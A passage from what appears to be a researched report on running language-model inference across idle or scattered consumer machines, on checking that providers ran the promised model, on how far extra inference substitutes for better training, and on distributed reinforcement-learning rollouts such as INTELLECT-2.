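The classifier removed 60 per cent of the candidates while preserving 96 per cent of the acceptance rate. Even so, drafting pays only above a certain bandwidth. If drafting takes no time, and checking several candidates takes no longer than computing one token, Chen and colleagues' formula simplifies to

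minimum bandwidth = B × (N − a) × D ÷ [(a − 1) × (delay + computing time)]

where B is the number of requests, N the candidates sent for each, a the average number of tokens accepted per round, and D the data per token. The delay and computing time are per machine. LLaMA-30B sends about 13 kilobytes per token. Suppose that each request sends ten candidates and gains three tokens, with a delay of 50 ms and 20 ms of computing. A batch of 32 requests then needs about 170 Mbps, while a single request needs about 5 Mbps. Drafting therefore suits one impatient user better than a large batch on a home connection. In the tests, which used batches of 32, it raised output by 12.5 per cent at 45 Gbps and by 1 per cent at 500 Mbps, but lowered it by about a fifth at 250 Mbps. BloomBee switches drafting off when the link is too slow, and compression when the link is fast enough not to need it.

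At 20 Mbps, compression alone raised output by 18 per cent and dividing the batch alone raised it by 40 per cent. Together they raised it by 76 per cent, to 67 tokens per second, compared with about 38 for Petals and 46 for Helix, another system for mixed GPUs. With 32 requests sharing that output, each received about two tokens per second. The best result at 45 Gbps was 117 tokens per second, so a link more than 2,000 times slower reduced output by less than half.

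In these tests, Chen and colleagues limited the bandwidth between neighbouring machines but do not mention adding delay. They also ran a test over real distances, with an A100 in California and gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada. BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second in that test, Petals 89 and Helix 66. The gain over Petals was smaller because the links were fast, at 280 to 643 Mbps.

Using fewer computers can also increase speed. When Chen and colleagues moved the stored data on earlier tokens into ordinary memory, the model fitted on two cards instead of three. At 20 Mbps, this setup was 22 per cent faster than the original three cards because the data made one fewer hop.

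### Whole models on idle machines

*PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights on one graphics card and split between two. A single RTX 4090 produced 55.7 tokens per second, and the average answer took 17 seconds. Two weaker gaming cards that belonged to the same participant produced 7.1 tokens per second, and the average answer took 160 seconds. Some of the difference comes from the weaker cards, but the result still favours a model that fits on one device.

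*Minions* (Li, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that several teams at Apple use to run jobs on idle Macs, with a whole model on each Mac. A central server splits a job, such as processing a large set of documents, into subtasks and queues them. A free Mac requests a subtask from the server and records in a shared database that it has taken it. The database accepts only one such record per subtask, so two Macs can't do the same work. The Mac then downloads the input and, if necessary, the model, runs the model on its own GPU and uploads the result. A Mac's owner can set it to run a particular team's jobs first.

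Before Minions, some jobs waited more than ten hours for a place on Apple's central GPUs. With it, jobs can often start within minutes. The shorter wait is a real benefit, but its size depends on how overloaded the central GPUs were, and a job that starts in minutes on slow machines could finish later than one that waits for fast GPUs. Li and colleagues don't report how many Macs took part, what size models they ran, or how many tokens or documents they processed. They give the infrastructure cost as zero, meaning that Apple bought no new hardware. The supply of machines isn't automatic, because employees often message colleagues to ask them to run the software for a while.

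In September 2026, Nvidia released a similar free program for home networks, PAIR (Personal AI Router), according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Launches Free Tool That Links Idle Computers* (2026). PAIR sends each AI request to one computer on the network that already has the right model and isn't busy, for example with a game. It doesn't split models or combine the machines' memory, and Nvidia states that the devices do not become a single virtual GPU.

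In a demonstration that NVIDIA calls unofficial, an AI agent divided the sorting of a household's inbox among five subagents, all using a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. The job took 18 minutes on one laptop, and 8 minutes 48 seconds when the laptop shared it with a small desktop AI computer and a machine with an RTX 5090. NVIDIA gives no time for the RTX 5090 alone, so some of the gain may come from adding a faster card rather than from sharing the work. It also warns that a task dominated by one long chain of reasoning may benefit less.

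### Machines that drop out

Computers drop out when people close their laptops, start games or lose their connections. This disrupts a split model most, because every server stores data on the earlier tokens of a text, and that data is lost when the server drops out. In Petals, the user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. If a server fails, the user's computer sends the saved inputs to another server with the same layers, which rebuilds the missing data in one pass.

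Borzunov and colleagues tested how Petals handles failures in 2023 by running a smaller version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one computer and making some of the messages between them fail. Generating a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 4,100 messages, so if one in a thousand fails, there are typically four failures per text. At that rate, restarting after each failure cut the speed from 15.5 tokens per second to 0.48, while Petals' method slowed only from 10.7 to 7.8. When one message in a hundred failed, the restarting version didn't finish within an hour, but Petals still produced 2.2 tokens per second.

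A network also has to replace the layers that a departing machine held. Parallax assigns a new GPU layers starting where capacity is lowest, and it replans the whole arrangement if no complete copy of the model remains. Tong and colleagues found that this planning takes less than 10 ms for 256 GPUs. They did not measure how long GPUs take to load their new layers, or how well the service runs while machines are leaving.

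Dropouts are much less serious when each device runs a whole model. Each Mac in Minions reports to the server every five minutes while it works on a subtask. If the reports stop, a watchdog program returns the subtask to the queue and another Mac starts it again. The network loses at most the work done on one subtask and the time before the watchdog detects the dropout. In PolyLink's tests of single devices, between 0 and 5 per cent of requests failed, with the highest rate on a MacBook running a model with 7 billion weights.

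### What the owner of a machine can see

A computer that runs a whole model normally has to read the whole prompt, and splitting the model across computers doesn't solve this privacy problem. Borzunov and colleagues warned in both papers that whoever holds Petals' first layers can recover the user's text from the numbers sent to them. They advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network.

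Even inside Apple, some people hesitated to send their data to another team's Macs because of confidentiality concerns, so Li and colleagues let teams keep separate databases and separate groups of machines. This reduces the risk, but it also leaves fewer idle machines for any one job to use. PAIR keeps prompts on the home network and encrypts the traffic between machines.

Prompts sent to strangers' machines need technical protection. Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* is meant to provide it using the security hardware in Macs. The service, which is in public testing, encrypts each request before it leaves the user's application and sends it only to Macs whose hardware it has verified. Eigen Labs says the Macs' owners can't read the prompts, but this is the company's description of its own product.

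### Checking that the right model ran

A stranger paid to run a large model can save computation by running a smaller or more compressed one instead, and the user may not notice. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that nobody can tell a model with 70 billion weights from one with 7 billion by its answers alone if the smaller model answers those particular questions correctly.

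Cryptography can in principle prove that a computer performed a given calculation, but it is far too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. Proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days.

Repeating the calculation on a trusted machine takes less computation, but two machines can get different results even when both run the model correctly. GPUs round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and a tiny change can alter which token the model picks. Karvonen and colleagues mention a test in which the same model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different outputs.

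Their own method allows for these differences. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. The checker runs the trusted model over the finished answer, adds the same noise, and finds which token that model would have chosen at each point. More than 98 per cent of tokens match. Where one doesn't, the checker measures how far its score fell below that of the token the trusted model would have chosen. Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model produces larger or more frequent ones. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated models compressed to 4 bits from the originals.

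Checking an answer is several times faster than generating it, because the trusted machine can process the whole answer at once. But somebody still has to own a trusted machine that can run the model, so a network would check only a random sample of answers. Mixed hardware also makes checking harder, and a volunteer network may contain dozens of types of GPU. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two types of data-centre GPU, the smallest change they tested became difficult to detect for one model.

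Random checks on ordinary requests also help against providers that cheat more carefully. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers providers that recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, and providers that try to imitate its answers.

Other proposals use financial penalties. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues suggested that servers could leave a deposit and lose it if they were caught returning a wrong result. PolyLink reduces a device's pay when other models judge its answers to be poor. In a test on 50 good and 50 bad answers, a large judge model caught 49 of the bad ones but also rejected 6 good ones. A small judge model caught 33 and rejected 1. Neither judge can identify which model wrote an answer, so a device running a substitute model that writes plausible text would still be paid.

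### The jobs that suit scattered machines

These systems work, and work best on batch jobs with a model that fits on one device. The network then carries only the question and the answer, a device that drops out loses one subtask, and no user waits for the next word. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists document review, meeting summaries and data generation among the jobs without strict time limits, and says people may wait up to half an hour for a research report. Chen and colleagues also designed BloomBee for offline work, although it splits its models across devices.

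The tests measure speed, waiting time and reliability, not improvements in the model's ability. The designers mostly try to leave the model's answers unchanged, which is why BloomBee uses lossless compression. Borzunov and colleagues measured accuracy only to check that storing the weights in 8 bits had not reduced it. BLOOM's average score on three language tests went from 70.1 to 70.3 per cent, and that of OPT-175B, a Meta model of similar size, from 75.3 to 74.9.

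## Controlled experiments: how far extra inference can replace better training

The system tests measured how fast scattered computers can produce a model's answers. To test whether more inference improves those answers, researchers keep the model's weights fixed, vary the amount of inference and count how many problems the model solves. They can do this in a single data centre, because the same weights produce equally good answers wherever they run.

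### Parallel attempts and serial reasoning

Extra inference can go into one long attempt or many separate ones. In serial reasoning, the model works longer on a single attempt, trying ideas, checking them and correcting mistakes. With parallel attempts, it starts the same problem afresh many times, and some procedure then picks one of the results. According to *More compute, more capability*, a summary of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), serial reasoning lets a model recover from errors, while parallel attempts raise the chance that at least one works.

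Weak devices are far better suited to parallel attempts than to serial reasoning. Parallel attempts exchange no data, so a thousand computers can make a thousand of them at once over slow connections. In serial reasoning, each token depends on the ones before it, so 999 of those computers would sit idle. Long attempts also strain the one computer that is working. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed frontier models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt and replaced the earlier text with a summary whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A gaming card generating 90 tokens per second would need about 15 hours to write 5 million tokens.

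Parallel attempts usually use tokens less efficiently than serial reasoning but finish sooner. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 32 billion weights on competition mathematics. Longer reasoning reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but parallel attempts could reach it 1.6 times faster. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that easy questions benefit most from serial revision and hard ones from a mixture of serial revision and parallel attempts. With the best mixture for each level of difficulty, 64 attempts did as well as 256 purely parallel ones. A network limited to separate attempts may therefore need up to four times as much computing for the same result.

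### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, it needs 10,000 attempts for the same chance. If the success rate is zero, adding devices does not help.

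Adding steps to a problem lowers p quickly. In an example from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. With twenty steps it would need more than 700,000. If better training raised the chance of getting each step right to 90 per cent, six attempts would be enough for an even chance on the twenty-step problem.

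A model's average score doesn't determine how much it would gain from more attempts. One model might score 50 per cent because it has an even chance on every question, and ten attempts would then take it to 99.9 per cent. Another might always solve half the questions and never the other half, so it would stay at 50 per cent however many attempts it made.

### Software repair with 250 attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many problems a model solves at least once as the number of attempts grows. In its best-known result, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempted SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects. The model edited each project's code, and the project's tests checked the change. The model solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt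 passed for 56 per cent. The best system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 per cent with a single attempt.

The attempts were independent, so 250 computers could have made one each if each could hold the model. However, the comparison favours the weaker model. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to find the successful attempts and to score them, whereas a programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet. The stronger system also had only one try. The tests for 11.3 per cent of the issues gave inconsistent results, although leaving those issues out changed little.

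Very weak models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, went from 0.27 to 57 per cent on mathematics questions. But all eight Pythia models failed every programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. If so, how much a model gains from extra inference in a subject could depend on how much of that subject was in its training data.

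Repeated attempts could also save money. Using the same tools, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. With equal computing, the better model size depended on the task. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights solved more mathematics questions than the version with 70 billion, but the larger version nearly always did better on competitive programming.

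### Problems that more attempts do not reach

Brown and colleagues' curves often rose steadily with each tenfold increase in attempts, which might suggest that enough attempts would eventually solve every problem. Epoch AI tested this in October 2025 by running GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath, 32 times each. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

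| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The gains shrank with every doubling, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never pass 50 per cent. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Ten problems are too few to rule out success rates well below 1 per cent, but the result makes it unlikely that many problems needed just a few more attempts.

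Epoch AI's results offer little support for the idea that a network could solve more problems by running different models on different machines. Across all their runs, the models it had tested solved 57 per cent of the problems between them, and it estimated that more runs would still leave the total below 70 per cent. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other set of runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system that could search the web.

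Within eight months, new models went well beyond the estimated limit for repeated attempts by the old ones. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reported in June that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87 per cent on the same tiers of the benchmark. Some of that rise came from repairs to the test, since Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Faulty answer keys had probably made some of the "unsolved" problems impossible to get right.

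### Choosing among the attempts

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if a verifier can identify it, for example by testing a program or checking every step of a formal proof.

Without a verifier, a user can take the most common answer, a method called majority voting. If 40 per cent of a model's attempts are right and the rest are spread over many different wrong answers, a vote will almost always pick the right one. But if 30 per cent are right and 40 per cent make the same mistake, the vote will pick the mistake, and extra devices will only make that outcome more certain. Voting can therefore make a model give its most frequent answer consistently, but it discards the rare correct answers that repeated attempts are meant to find.

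When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama 3 8B at mathematics questions from 100 to 10,000, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They then tried to select the right answers by voting and with a reward model, a second model that scores each attempt. With the best of these methods, the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, so the extra attempts barely improved the answers a user would receive.

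Tests for software are verifiers too, but imperfect ones, because faulty programs can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this puts a ceiling on repeated attempts. If an attempt is correct with probability p, and wrong but good enough to pass with probability f, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = p ÷ (p + f)

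This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If p is 10 per cent and f is 5 per cent, a third of the accepted programs are wrong, however many computers produced them. A model that gets 80 per cent right at the first attempt is therefore still more accurate.

To see how often incorrect programs pass tests, Stroebl and colleagues had models keep writing short programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran that program through a much more thorough set. Weaker models were more likely to produce programs that passed the first set but failed the second. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited computing power.

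Another experiment gave a model credit for each correct program it returned and deducted points for each faulty one. The best number of attempts was often below ten. A model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the deduction for a faulty program was larger than the credit for a correct one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

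These results depend on the tests Stroebl and colleagues used, which people wrote for simple programming exercises. Better tests would raise the ceiling, and a proof checker removes it because the checker accepts no false proofs. A large network of weak machines is therefore much better suited to formal mathematics than to ordinary programming, provided the model has some chance of finding the proof.

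### Small models against large ones

Snell and colleagues asked whether a company should spend its computing on a larger model or on more inference with a smaller one. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics questions, sorted into five levels of difficulty by the model's success rate over 2,048 attempts. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many weights and answered each question once.

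Both sides had the same total computing for training and inference. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. If the large model has M times as many weights, the small one can therefore use

M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens) × (M − 1)

times its normal inference before it has spent as much. Snell and colleagues compared three levels of use. With M at 14, the formula gives the following:

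| Inference tokens per training token | Extra inference for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

When a model gets little use, most of the compute saved by choosing a smaller one comes from training, and this leaves a lot of compute for extra inference. The small model with extra inference generally beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, and at low levels of use it also won on some of the harder ones. The larger model was usually the better choice when use was heavy. It was also usually better on the hardest questions, where extra inference helped very little.

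Unlike the company in this experiment, a network of home computers uses an open-weight model that somebody else has already paid to train, so it has no training compute to save and can only add inference. The results by difficulty therefore apply to it more directly than those by level of use. Snell and colleagues also gave the small model special training in revising its answers and did not count the compute needed to judge each question's difficulty, and both choices favored extra inference.

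Later small models did much better. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights, using extra inference, beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics questions. A model with 7 billion weights beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on that set and on a harder competition, while using inference more efficiently. Since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 already reason at length, beating them is more impressive than beating a model that answers at once.

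A phone or an ordinary laptop can hold a model of that size. But the best strategy depended on the small model, the difficulty of the question and the reward model that guided the search, which also needs hardware to run on. The result supports using small devices for competition mathematics, but because every question had a single, definite answer, it gives little reason to expect the same in law or medicine.

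### Teams of agents

Many real tasks are too long for a single answer. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reacting to the results. Several agents can divide a task and message each other. The messages are short texts, so a slow home connection would carry them easily, but each computer would need to hold a whole model good enough to do its share.

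*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one of the four kinds of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. The other three had a coordinator, direct discussion among the agents, or both. Every system had the same total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

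| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Over all tasks and types of team, the average change from a single agent's performance was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used up their budget discussing them. Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent scored above about 45 per cent.

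Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of inference among agents, so their results don't show whether adding more inference from idle computers would help. A team that loses when each agent gets a quarter of the steps might win if each got the full number. The separate agents were also not a fair test of repeated attempts, because there was no vote on their answers and no check of them. The 45 per cent threshold is only a tendency. It comes from a statistical model that explains little more than a third of the variation, and two of the six tasks used 20 problems each.

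*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) provides more direct evidence on team size, using growing teams of agents that build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Total token use grew throughout. The study measured token use rather than quality, but its results suggest that a thousand computers would be more useful on separate projects than on a single one, where they would mostly add discussion.

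### Frontier models with larger budgets

AISI tested frontier models on tasks in several fields with increasing token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25 per cent. In the cybersecurity tests, models solved about 8 per cent of tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, tokens beyond the usual budget brought no improvement. AISI thinks extra inference helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

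Longer tasks also require more inference. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, uses millions on an hour's work, and can use billions on a week's work. Much of a long task has to be done in order. A home computer generating 90 tokens per second would need nearly two weeks to produce even 100 million tokens one after another.

Another AISI study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's progress by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. But at a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. Even with the full 59 per cent gain, GPT-4o would have averaged fewer than three steps.

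### How steeply returns diminish

Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that the computing needed for further gains from inference grows very quickly. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy rising in an almost straight line as inference increased. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he points out that each step along the chart's horizontal axis multiplies the computing instead of adding to it, so each equal gain in accuracy requires several times as much extra computing as the last. By his reading of the chart, o1's accuracy rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent with a hundredfold increase in inference. If the first 30 points took 9 extra units of computing, the next 30 took 90.

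Ord compares this with Brown and colleagues' results, where repeated attempts produced a similar line between about 20 and 80 per cent. Brute force typically requires inference to grow this way, though Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force. The most expensive version of OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It used more than 1,000 times as much inference as the cheapest o1 and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person.

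Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) applied the argument to agents. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, but about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, roughly a software engineer's wage. Every model had a task length beyond which more spending hardly helped.

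These dollar figures are rough, and Ord warns that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1. The method also overstates the cost of an hour of work, because it divides the whole spending limit by the length of a typical task, although part of that limit pays for much longer tasks that the model also completes. Neither problem affects the finding that each model's curve flattens.

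Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that high costs don't last, estimating that the price of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Ord had assumed that prices would fall fourfold each year, so o3's thousandfold expense would take five years to become affordable. At Epoch AI's rates, it would take three to four.

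Much of this fall comes from training. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and train other models to reason more briefly. Cheaper chips also help, but only for people who buy them. A network of existing home computers would benefit mainly from new weights, so its costs would fall fastest when somebody else trained a better model.

The two sides also disagree about reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's o1 charts to compare it with extra inference. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 per cent, half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. Matching the full gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers the figure unreliable because the charts have few points and no numbers on the computing axis, and because newer training methods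 may get much better returns. It agrees that inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already sometimes do. But reinforcement learning also enables a model to do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

### When the better model gets extra inference too

Brown and colleagues' software result and Snell and colleagues' comparison both set many attempts by a weak model against one attempt by a stronger system. The owner of the stronger model can make many attempts as well. Suppose that the weak model succeeds with probability w and the strong one with probability s. To match k attempts by the strong model, the weak one needs

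k × ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(1 − w)

attempts, where ln is the natural logarithm. If w is 1 per cent and s is 20 per cent, the weak model needs 22 attempts for every one by the strong model. It needs 22 to match a single attempt and 2,200 to match a hundred. Brown and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Within a family of models, the curves for weaker and stronger members had about the same shape, and the weaker members needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts.

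Public test scores also support the objection. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every level of inference. To score 70 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with ten times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla, however, gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. Beyond a certain point, the less-trained models stopped improving.

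Models with more training may also be newer and use better methods, so training compute doesn't account for all of this difference. A fairer comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model takes up about 11 GB and fits on one gaming card, while the larger needs nearly 60 GB. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference that Ruiloba Portilla examined. It also gained five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, though the smaller model gained more on one agent test.

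In AISI's cybersecurity tests, extra inference let an older model overtake the newest models on a small budget, but the newest models gained more from the same increase. With 2.5 million tokens, the older model could reliably complete tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, while the newest models could complete tasks that take about two hours. With 20 times as many tokens, the older model could complete four-hour tasks and the newest models could complete tasks of about 14 hours. An earlier AISI test also found that newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained less.

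The objection matters less on tasks where both models have some chance of success and a verifier can recognise it. In the example above, the strong model reaches 99 per cent after about 20 attempts, and further attempts add almost nothing. The weak model reaches the same level after about 460. At the 2024 prices that Brown and colleagues used, one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost as much as 24 by the DeepSeek model, so a user with a fixed budget did better with DeepSeek, the weaker model.

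But a data centre can also run the weaker model, usually at a lower cost per token than a home computer. Ord expects that rapid growth in inference at deployment would somewhat reduce the importance of open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights still has to supply the computing. To beat a frontier model on a problem that both can sometimes solve, a home network would need to compensate for its weaker model by making many times more attempts than the frontier model's owner was willing to pay for. Adding computers would not help with a problem that the network's model can never solve.

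## Training experiments in which scattered devices do the inference

Making more attempts with fixed weights helps only on problems that the model can already sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning can raise that limit, because a trainer uses the attempts to improve the weights, so the next attempts come from a better model. This is the most direct way for inference on scattered devices to make a model more capable, and several groups have tried it.

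### One round of reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments use a method called GRPO or a close variant of it. Each round has six steps:

1. The trainer picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Machines that run the current model make several attempts (rollouts) at each task.
3. A verifier scores every attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
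4. The trainer compares each score with the others for the same task.
5. It changes the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.
6. It sends the new weights to the machines that make the attempts.

In step 4, the trainer calculates

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.7, and each failure has an advantage of −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group even though generating it took just as much inference.

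The backward pass needs more arithmetic than the forward pass, but generating the attempts still takes more GPU-hours, according to Epoch AI, because the GPU spends most of that time fetching weights. Attempts also vary in length, so a trainer that waits for all of them is delayed by the slowest.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which rollouts took about 70, 85 and over 90 per cent of the time in each round. In their own tests, which used shorter answers, the share was 49 per cent, or 58 per cent with long reasoning. The share therefore depends on the task and grows as models reason for longer.

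The machines that make the attempts need only the latest weights, and they return text and scores, which are small. But the weights are large, so they take a long time to send over a slow connection, and they may be out of date by the time an attempt is finished.

### INTELLECT-2

In May 2025, Prime Intellect published the first large test with outside contributors. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company continued training QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The company trained the model on its own cluster, while contributors around the world ran the model's attempts at 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Each round had 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks. Epoch AI puts the number of contributing machines or servers at more than 800.

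The weights took up 62 GB, too much for any single gaming card. Some contributors had full servers of H100s. Sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average, and enough checked attempts for the next round arrived 22 to 29 minutes later, depending on the length of the answers. The cycle took 36 to 43 minutes, about as long as two rounds of training. To avoid waiting, the trainer used attempts generated with weights that were two rounds old.

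Anyone could contribute, so Prime Intellect had to guard against several ways of cheating:

- **Running a different model.** Each contributor's software records a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens. A trusted machine runs the real model over the finished text and compares the fingerprints, up to 100 times faster than writing the text.
- **Having a small model write the text and the real model add the fingerprints.** The real model would then give many of the tokens a probability near zero, which the trusted machine can detect.
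- **Stopping early.** An attempt must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10 per cent.
- **Choosing easy tasks.** A formula based on the contributor's address and the round determines the tasks.

The fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1 per cent. The trusted machines checked a random sample of the work, and contributors who failed were penalised and removed. However, Jaghouar and colleagues list only one check on the scores that contributors reported, which is that they fall within the allowed range.

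Contributors did 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, partly because Prime Intellect discarded any group of attempts that all got the same score and requested more groups until it had a full batch.

The resulting model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
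| Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues think large gains were difficult because QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. They attribute the decline in instruction following to training only on mathematics and programming. They also tried to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a requested length, but the runs, two weeks in total, were too short.

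INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that strangers' machines can supply usable rollouts for a model of this size, but not that they can produce a much better model. Prime Intellect did not repeat the run with rollouts from its own data centre, which would have shown whether generating them remotely harmed training. According to Epoch AI, the company's next, larger run, INTELLECT-3, was centralised.

### Sending only the weights that changed

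On a home connection of 100 Mbps, downloading INTELLECT-2's 62 GB of weights would take 83 minutes. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that almost all of such a download is unnecessary, because each update leaves about 99 per cent of the weights stored on the devices unchanged.

The reason is rounding. The trainer keeps each weight as a 32-bit number, but it runs the model, as the devices do, on a copy rounded to 16 bits. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight typically has to move by about 1/256 of its own size before its rounded value changes. Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into updates, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate each time, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. For a weight of 0.01:

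- Movement needed: 0.01 ÷ 256 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵
- Movement per update: about 3 × 10⁻⁶
- Updates needed, all in the same direction: about 13

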